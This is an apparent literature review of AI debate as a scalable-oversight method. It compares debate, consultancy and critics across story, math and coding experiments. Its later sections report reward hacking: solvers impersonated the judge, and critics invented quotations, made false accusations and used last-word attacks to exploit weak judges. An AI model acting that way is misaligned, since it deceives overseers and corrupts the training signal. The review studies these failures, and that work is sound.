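
Choosing better judges did not make the arguments helpful in the two-turn experiment, but its judges had much less practice with debates than those in the study by Michael and colleagues. In that study, practice may also have exaggerated debate's advantage over consultancy. Participants had been judging debates since February, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June. When the regular feedback meetings began, participants already had plenty of experience with human debates and were still learning how to question an adviser. Adjusting for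 each judge's general skill does not correct for this difference in experience.

#### The questions

Parrish and colleagues removed questions marked as ambiguous but, unlike Michael and colleagues, did not require all careful readers to agree. If Parrish and colleagues are right that debate works least well when both answers have merit, Michael and colleagues excluded many of the hardest cases before their debates began.

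## Debates argued by language models

GPT-4 was a weak debater in the trial by Michael and colleagues. Two other projects from the same period tried to improve debates between language models. Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had the players write only opening statements. Khan and colleagues kept the replies but had each player write 16 drafts of every speech and use the most persuasive one.

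### Opening statements without replies

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan explains that earlier debates at Anthropic had gone badly because the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Opening statements are easier for them. Each player, a version of Claude 2, read a QuALITY story and wrote one such statement, arguing for its assigned answer and rebutting the most obvious objections without seeing the other player's argument. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, read both arguments but not the story.

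Players in this format have to guess what their opponents will say. In the Marta debate, the first player would have had to quote the whole postman sentence at the start, in case the opponent cut it short.

Radhakrishnan then trained the players to win and the judge to match the answer key. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions not used in training. The last column shows the baseline accuracy without help.

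| Training steps | Judge with the arguments | Judge without the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The arguments raised the judge's accuracy by about 6 percentage points before training and 11 after it. But the judge could answer two in three questions correctly without them, so the questions' wording or the model's training data probably revealed some of the answers.

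When both players were equally strong, making both stronger had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. But accuracy was much lower when the player with the wrong answer was stronger than its opponent.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates about science fiction stories from QuALITY. In their main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides. It prepared each speech in three steps, a method called best-of-16:

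1. The player wrote 16 drafts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, estimated how likely each draft was to persuade the judge.
3. The player used the draft with the highest estimate.

None of these steps needs the answer key, so the method would also work on a question whose answer nobody knows. Advisers in consultancies chose their speeches the same way.

The researchers tested language-model judges and 21 people, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

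| Condition | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No-help baseline | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full text | About 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judges' accuracy when guessing and their accuracy with the whole story. For human judges, the table's figures give 97%, which is too high. The 89% used for human accuracy with the full text is how often Pang and colleagues' readers matched the key on hard questions in general, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every careful reader had agreed. If people with the full text could answer all of those correctly, debate closed 70% of the gap. The human baseline is also approximate, because it comes from a separate run with 24 questions.

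Human judges could often tell which of their verdicts to trust. In debates where they asked no questions, they were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

These results look very different from those of Michael and colleagues, who found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 was the player. Best-of-16 selection cannot fully explain the difference, because Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without any selection in their first pilot, and debate still beat consultancy. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 models, people judging finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time. The two teams also used different instructions for the players, different rules and different judges, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

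### Persuasive players and accurate judges

To find out whether better players help or mislead the judge, Khan and colleagues made 20 players from four language models. Some players used their first draft, some chose among several, and some revised their drafts after criticism. The researchers had them debate each other and gave each an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players. If two players have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

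1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 on a scale where unaided Claude 2.1 had 0, so it should win about 69% of debates between the two.

Players were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for players with higher ratings. The researchers then had each player debate a copy of itself about different questions. Judges were more accurate when the player had a higher rating, whether the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Human judges were less accurate in debates between two weaker players than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models.

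In consultancies, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so selection could improve their arguments for wrong answers more.

The formula can also be applied to unequal players. If a judge is right 76% of the time when two copies of a player debate, having the right answer is worth about 200 rating points. A player rated 200 points above its opponent could therefore win half its debates with the wrong answer. The gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo was roughly that large when both used best-of-16. The calculation is rough because the advantage varies with the player, but it agrees with Radhakrishnan's findings on mismatched players.

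### Why selection could favour the right answer

One possible reason is that the text contains better evidence for the right answer, and more drafts give a player more chances to find it. Suppose the question is whether Marta's letter came that day, and the best evidence that it didn't is a line saying the postman passed "without stopping". If each draft has a 20% chance of quoting that line, a single draft will probably miss it, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 drafts will include it. The other player can choose its most fluent draft, but it can't find a line in which the postman delivers a letter, because the text doesn't contain one.

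The players' behaviour fits this explanation. Stronger players used more and longer verified quotations and invented fewer. When people reached the wrong verdict, the most common cause was that the player with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, a weakness that selection directly addresses.

Selection also helps the side defending the wrong answer, perhaps more. The estimates for that side's drafts varied more widely, so choosing the best one brought a larger improvement. The judge in a consultancy sees only that argument, while the judge in a debate also sees the best argument for the right answer, which may contain the line that the first argument leaves out.

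The players' replies to each other seem to matter less than this comparison. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and in the first round neither player has seen the other's speech. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell.

This explanation suggests that debate will help less with disputes about interpretation. If the question is whether Marta's mother knows the old letter by heart, both sides can quote the creases and the place behind the clock. Writing more drafts will not give either player a decisive line to quote, and the winner may just be the player who explains the same lines more attractively.

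Treating the ratings as a measure of persuasion alone is also a problem. They depended most on the choice of language model, and a better model finds better quotations as well as writing more convincingly. The rise in accuracy may therefore come largely from better reading. When a model other than the judge selected the drafts, accuracy was lower and increased less clearly with the players' skill.

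### Three text tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results held beyond QuALITY. They added two tasks in which the players could read a hidden text:

- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about passages from Wikipedia.
- GPQA-extractive has difficult science questions, and the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

Of the three datasets, only QuALITY contains many interpretive claims. A BoolQ question usually has a factual answer, which a model may already know. In GPQA-extractive, the text itself explains which answer is right, so the player with the wrong answer can find little in it to support their case. Success on all three tasks shows that players can pass on useful information from a text, but it is weaker evidence that they can settle what the text means.

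Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, choosing each speech from four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The three stronger judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or with only the question and answers. Gemma 7B, the weakest, was no more accurate after a debate than with only the question and answers. Every judge was most accurate when it could read the text.

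Stronger players made judges more accurate on the text tasks, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found. Choosing from four drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without making the judge clearly more accurate. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Kenton and colleagues had the player's own model choose the draft, and it chose from four drafts rather than 16. Still, only Khan and colleagues found a strong link between players' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy.

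Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference either. Kenton and colleagues note that the questions may be answerable from the opening speeches, in which case QuALITY is a poor test of whether pointing out an opponent's mistakes helps.

#### When the model chooses its side

In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy and open debate, a model defends its own answer, which was right 88% of the time on the text tasks. The model faces an opponent only in open debate. Judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy.

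This makes sense because the model was usually right and the judge usually believed it. An opponent makes the judge more sceptical, which helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right. The model made about seven right choices for every wrong one, so an opponent could raise the judge's overall accuracy only if each point lost on the right choices came with a gain of more than seven points on the wrong ones.

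Judges did catch many more wrong choices in open debate than in open consultancy. They caught few in consultancy because the adviser was about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Someone who wants the most correct answers would therefore do better with the adviser, while someone checking a model for mistakes would do better with debate.

### If the judge can read the text

A judge that could fit the story into its input did better by reading it than by hearing two players argue about it. For Khan and colleagues' model judges, the difference was about 17 percentage points. Debate is therefore hard to recommend as a replacement for reading, but it makes more sense when the judge does not have time to read the text or the text is too long.

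A judge who can read the text may still miss its point, and debate could help then too. Testing this would require comparing a judge that has only the text with one that has both the text and a debate. Kenton and colleagues did not include the second condition. Parrish and colleagues came closest, in experiments with human judges who had limited time with the story, and the arguments did not help.

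Kenton and colleagues' other tasks offer indirect evidence, because the judge could see everything the players saw. These were mainly questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. On the tasks without images:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
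| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, so the players were no more capable than the judge. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments.

Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates that misled Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the player with the wrong answer won by interpreting it to suit that answer. The judge was misled even though it saw the same material as the players, and seeing the same material would not protect a judge in a debate about an ambiguous sentence either.

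### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require working out the rule that transforms coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Neither had to defend an assigned answer. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

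The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The critic helped in three of five pairings:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
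| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge. The players in all five pairings were better than the judge at solving the problems, so that advantage alone was not enough.

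The judge also had to check what the critic said. The successful judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the debates they judged correctly. gpt-oss-20B did so in 31%, compared with 82% when there was no critic, and often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it.

Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also warn that it does not apply directly to debates with two assigned sides, and they did not test tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The condition does suggest why hiding a story makes debate look useful. The players have read the story and the judge has not, so the players are almost certain to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once the judge can read the story too, a critic has to notice something the judge missed, such as the worn creases in the Marta story. The judge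 can then reread the line and consider what it implies, but cannot test the inference as one can test a program by running it.

Replies again added nothing. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only its opening. Elasky and colleagues conclude that when the aim is only to get a verdict, a single independent criticism can replace a debate and takes fewer resources.

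### Looking for agreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with collaboration. Two models that had given different answers tried to find the point on which their disagreement depended. After each turn, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker model gave the verdict.

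The debates used 620 difficult exam questions that exactly one of the two debating models had answered correctly. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |

These judges did much better with debate than with no help, but on average they did worse than when both models explained their answers separately. Replies in the debates may have confused the judges instead of exposing mistakes. Collaboration did better than debate or separate explanations, but it did not beat always following the more accurate model in each pair, which would have scored about 64.6%.

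Whether collaboration beat debate depended on the judge. In a further comparison using the first pair of models, collaboration was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups. These figures compare the two methods with each other, so they do not show that debate made stronger judges worse than they were alone.

In the collaborations, the models agreed at least 96% of the time, which left the weak judges little to decide. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted almost every agreed answer, usually even when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum game partly to avoid that assumption.

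### How old the text experiments are

The three projects on hidden texts used models from 2024 or earlier, while the later experiments with newer players used other material.

| Experiment | Players | Material | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | QuALITY | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | QuALITY | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro | QuALITY, BoolQ, science explanations and six other tasks | In three of nine tasks |
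| Elasky and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming and grid puzzles | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | Exam questions | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Statements about science and technology | No |

The newer results do not show that stronger models make debate reliably useful to model judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

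In debates about texts, newer models should at least avoid some of the mistakes that earlier ones made. When human judges reached the wrong verdict in Khan and colleagues' debates, poor quotations from the player with the right answer contributed in 67% of cases, and a failure to answer the opponent contributed in 26%. But in 14% of these debates, the right answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. Better quotation would help less in such debates, and a newer model defending the wrong answer would also be better at making its own inference sound natural.

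## Training models on the verdicts

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using the judge's verdicts to train the players. This was more ambitious than most of the experiments so far, which left the players unchanged.

### The training loop

A model trained this way goes through the same cycle many times:

1. The model argues both sides of a question.
2. The judge reads the transcript and states how probable each answer is.
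3. Each side's probability becomes its reward. If the judge gives the first answer 70%, the speeches for it earn 0.7 and the speeches for the other answer earn 0.3.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that it produces more speeches like the ones that earned more.
5. The adjusted model debates itself again.

Experimenters use an answer key only to find out whether the speeches that win also lead the judge to the right answers.

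Training on the verdicts and picking the best of 16 drafts both favour speeches that please the judge, but only training changes the model. A habit that wins debates about one story then carries over to debates about other stories, whether that habit is searching for the line that settles the question or sounding certain.

### When winning depends on being right

Training can teach both habits because each earns a higher reward. The judge's accuracy depends on which habit still makes a difference once both players have it.

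Suppose a judge must decide whether Marta's letter came that day, and starts at even odds. The line in which the postman passes "without stopping" multiplies the odds that it didn't come by 4, and only one player can use it. A confident tone multiplies the odds of whichever answer it supports by 5. If both players sound confident, the effects of tone cancel out and the judge ends at 4 to 1, or 80%, for the right answer, just as if neither had sounded confident. But if an adviser argues alone, in a confident tone, that the letter came, there is no opponent to cancel the effect of the tone or cite the line about the postman, and the judge ends up 83% sure of the wrong answer.

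One might therefore expect debate training to favour true readings and consultancy training to favour mere persuasion. The argument fails if a trick works better for one side, for example because that side speaks last or has an answer that is easier to make attractive. It also requires evidence that only one side can use. When both sides can quote the same lines, as in the dispute over what Marta's mother knows, the factor of 4 shrinks towards 1, and training mostly rewards the better presentation.

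### Training on stories

For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models on the verdicts of debates about QuALITY stories. They took questions from the hard subset, assigned one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and hid the story from the judge. Each debate had two turns, an opening and a reply, and the debaters gave their speeches simultaneously in each turn.

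#### Preparing the judge

The researchers first had to improve their judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The probabilities it gave when prompted were overconfident, which would have made the rewards unreliable. Its verdicts also matched a lone adviser's answer 72% of the time, although that answer was right only half the time.

They therefore trained the judge further on verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They also replaced the percentage that the judge wrote down with the probability it assigned to each player's name when it announced the winner. These changes made the judge more accurate and its confidence more realistic. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained the players. Radhakrishnan had trained both together, which makes it harder to tell how much the speeches had improved.

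#### Preparing the players

The player was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that could take in a whole story. It first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then learned from debates against itself.

In each of these debates, the researchers trained one side and had it write two versions of every speech. There were two openings and two replies to follow each opening, so the judge scored four endings. Each reply's score was the judge's confidence at the end of its debate, and each opening's score was the average score of the two endings that followed it. Each debate therefore gave three pairs of speeches to compare. A round of training had one debate for each side of 1,252 questions, which added 7,512 pairs.

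The model learned from these pairs through a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better output of each pair more likely without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. The standard method uses only the fact that one speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches earned rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model's target was to prefer the first with probability

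*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

When the rewards are 0.80 and 0.60, *P* is 80%. When they are 0.60 and 0.59, *P* is 52%, so the model learns very little from the pair. The researchers also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence, as Michael and colleagues had done with human players. A model trained this way won only 41% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence.

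#### What the training changed

The researchers tested the players on 433 other questions. Before self-play, the model won an estimated 31% of its debates against the other versions saved during training, and afterwards it won 67%. When the model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after training than before (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

They also trained an adviser to persuade the same judge without an opponent. After this training, the judge accepted the adviser's answer about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

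Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over all saved versions of the models.

| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An adviser for each answer, in separate sessions whose results the researchers average | 72% |
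| Double consultancy | An adviser for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two players who can reply to each other | 77% |

Hearing and comparing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. Rebuttal may not account for all of the other two, because the advisers had trained without an opponent and might have argued less well as a result.

The transcripts suggest that they did. After training, the debating model quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The adviser quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The adviser had no opponent whose well-supported speech would make an unsupported one look weak.

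The debaters' replies looked like rebuttals but seem to have had little effect on the judge. In one debate about why a family is travelling together, one player said they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets, and quoted a character who looks forward to having "all the babies we want". The other said they were travelling to make money, and quoted the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. Each called its answer "explicitly stated", although neither quotation gives a reason for the journey. In the second turn, each accused the other of misinterpreting a character's words. Both accusations were reasonable, so they gave the judge little help in choosing.

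The researchers also checked whether the models had only learned to persuade one judge. They gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The debaters' success with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. The debaters' skills carried over to another judge, but both judges came from OpenAI and may have shared some weaknesses.

The experiment is still the most direct evidence that training on verdicts can help with questions about stories. But the gain was small, and the researchers did not report separate results for interpretive claims and well-hidden facts. Quoting more of the story would help most with the hidden facts.

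### Models that choose their own answers

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so their training could make a model a better advocate but did not reward it for choosing the better reading. Two projects from 2026 instead let a model propose an answer and trained a critic to attack it. Both used mathematics, where software can check the answer, and neither tested interpretive claims.

#### Less exploitation of the judge

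In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in an American mathematics competition. The model played both solver and critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times on whether its final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

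The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge reads the solution and there is no critic. The researchers also trained a model directly on the answer key to estimate the best the other models could do.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

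The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-point gain is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

After the peak, the solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because someone training a model without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot know when to stop.

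The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its speeches grew longer and it won on almost every problem. The researchers got their results only after limiting its speeches to between 50 and 150 words, and they concede that such a limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and by the end of training it rarely confirmed any. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply kept the weak judge more accurate, though those replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

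Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that much of what the critic wrote was superficial bluster.

#### Better answers from worse verdicts

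Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, using the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The proposer and the critic were both Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They again compared debate with a proposer without a critic and a proposer trained on the answer key.

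With a critic, the proposer's accuracy ended up between the two comparisons. Wells and colleagues show this in learning curves from one training run per method, and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. With the stronger Qwen model as the judge, the methods no longer clearly differed, because that judge could recognise almost all correct answers from the start.

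In the longer, four-speech debate, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language. Sometimes it agreed that a proposal was correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct proposals, but the proposals kept getting better.

This is possible because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem with each other. Suppose half the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The verdicts are nearly useless for telling which attempts are right. But correct attempts receive an average reward of 0.10 and wrong ones 0.02, compared with an overall average of 0.06, so the model learns to produce more correct ones. Conversely, a judge that is right about most answers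 will still train the model to make a particular kind of mistake if it favors that kind. A judge's accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how useful its verdicts are for training.

Wells and colleagues blame the exploitation on two rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected the proposal, and it always had the last word. They suggest penalising the critic for attacks the proposer can show are baseless, and having both players write their last speeches at the same time.

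### Is it necessary to train the critic?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a judge better reward labels, the "correct" or "incorrect" marks that a training algorithm would use, but they did not train any models. Their tasks were programming problems and grid puzzles, so the results do not concern interpretation either. As already reported, adding a critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings.

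In those three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, while the judge's rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider this more useful for training than a drop in wrongful rejections. A model rewarded for flawed work learns to produce more of it, whereas a wrongly rejected solution only goes unrewarded.

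Their critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not trained to win. The critic in the experiment by Wells and colleagues was trained to win, and it led the judge to reject far more correct proposals. Testing reward labels before training therefore cannot show how good the labels will be once the critic has learned what convinces the judge.

One remedy would be to leave the critic untrained. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tests this using selection instead of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions and many critiques of each, and the researchers measured what happened as they selected more strongly for winning solutions and critiques. On programming problems, when they selected solutions by the judge's opinion alone, the solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and selecting the strongest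 critiques brought no significant further gain.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after preliminary experiments in which a critic that did not train with the solver was no better than no critic. The difference may come from how long the solver had to adapt. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting among ten or twenty solutions to one problem cannot teach a model a trick that works on all problems. But over a long training run, a solver could learn what a fixed critic always misses.

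### An unsuccessful attempt with stories

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to play prover-estimator debate about questions on texts from the QuALITY dataset. Each debate began with the claim that an answer was correct. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the final sub-claim was true. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to these decisions, and the prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

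Guan and Hou report that the training did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. The players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. They argue that model size does not fully explain the problem, because rules that favour honesty at equilibrium do not guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium.

The general point is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The theory assumes an estimator with enough computing power to keep its errors small, but the 1B model sometimes failed to give a valid probability, even in runs without training. The researchers also trusted a language model to settle the sub-claims because they assumed anyone with basic reading skills could easily answer the questions. In assuming this, they overlooked the disagreements among QuALITY's careful readers.

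### When nobody can check the answer

In the mathematics experiments, the researchers could tell that the judge was being fooled by comparing its verdicts with an answer key. If a model were trained on readings of unpublished letters or new contracts, the judge's confidence could rise in the same way while the readings got worse, and the training data would not reveal the problem. The trainers could mix in some QuALITY questions as a check, but a model might learn to read short science fiction well and still read contracts badly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model when there is no answer key. For interpretive claims, that would work only if the more powerful model did not share the judge's preference for certain kinds of argument.

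Training may also make a model better at persuading than at reading. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the model trained on the answer key got much worse at new problems, while the model trained on verdicts still earned nearly as much reward on new problems as before. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skill varies more from problem to problem. Stories probably differ at least as much as mathematics problems do. A tone that convinced the judge on one story will probably convince it on the next, whereas knowing why Marta keeps the letter behind the clock in one story doesn't help a model read another.

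The critic's tricks could also be more effective in debates about meaning. In the mathematics debates, the critic often quibbled about ambiguous wording in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. This rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, because the intended meaning was usually clear. When the dispute is about what a sentence in a story implies, the judge may have to resolve the ambiguity itself, with no calculation to fall back on. A limit of 150 words would also make it harder to defend a reading that depends on many small hints.

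A player who understands the text may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using rewards based on the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when its reward depended on its own assessment, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for the critic to learn from it.

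Finally, the reward doesn't account for questions with two good answers. Suppose two speeches support equally good readings equally well, but the judge prefers the phrasing of one and gives it 0.55 and the other 0.45. The formula used by Arnesen and colleagues would then have the model prefer that phrasing 67% of the time. One such pair does no harm, but a judge with a consistent preference would produce thousands of them, and the model would learn the preference as if it were evidence.

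A useful next experiment would combine the two lines of work, which none of the experiments described here did. A capable model would propose its own reading of a story, a critic would attack it with verified quotations, and the researchers would keep an answer key to themselves. They could then measure whether the model's first readings improve, separately for stated facts and for interpretive claims.

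## What leads a judge to the wrong verdict

In the mathematics experiments, critics trained on verdicts won with harsh language and made-up quotations. This is judge exploitation, which some papers call judge hacking. A player wins by taking advantage of the judge's errors instead of having the better-supported answer. How well this works depends on what influences judges besides the evidence.

### Manipulative styles in detective stories

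In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a manipulative style sways human judges. The debates were about who was responsible for a disappearance in each of four short detective stories. A claim about who is responsible is an interpretation of the text, and the story author's solution served as the answer key.

In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of a mystery website had suspected most. The players took turns giving three speeches each: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. They could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. The judge had not read the story.

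The researchers produced one plain debate per story, then rewrote one player's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles and left the rest unchanged. In the anchoring style, the player keeps measuring later evidence against a fact from the opening. In the other three, the player uses technical or legal vocabulary, says more than the point needs, or relies on common logical fallacies. They wrote two versions of each style for each side, which gave 64 altered debates in addition to the four plain ones.

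The researchers recruited 400 people online and kept the verdicts of 369. Most of those excluded had read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate and could earn a $0.50 bonus for naming the culprit.

66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker when that speaker used one of the styles, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The estimated shift towards the speaker using the style is half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

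| Style | Shift towards the altered side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Excess length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All styles together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

About 75 judges saw each style, which is too few to show that any style works or that one works better than another.

#### What the shift measures

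The 8.6 points come from jargon and padding selected for their effect on language models, so they are not the effect of a typical piece. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six language models, and rewrote it unless at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Training a player on verdicts also favours whatever has already worked on a judge, so the figure may still be a fair guide to what a trained player could do.

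Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches as they were in the plain debate, so no opponent pointed out a fallacy or complained about the jargon. The experiment therefore tests how well judges resist a style without the help that debate is supposed to give them. A reply can make up for some of a judge's weakness, as it did when Kenton and colleagues let the solver answer the critic in front of a weakened judge. Liu and colleagues also never altered both sides of a debate at once, although two players trained against each other would probably pick up the same habits.

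In the test of excess length, the longer speeches included an extra reason with its own supporting facts, so judges who moved towards them may have been responding to that evidence rather than to the length.

In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used one of the styles. When the second speaker used one, the second speaker's share rose from 29% to 50%. In these figures, only the second speaker benefited from using a style, but just 72 people judged plain debates, so the contrast could be noise.

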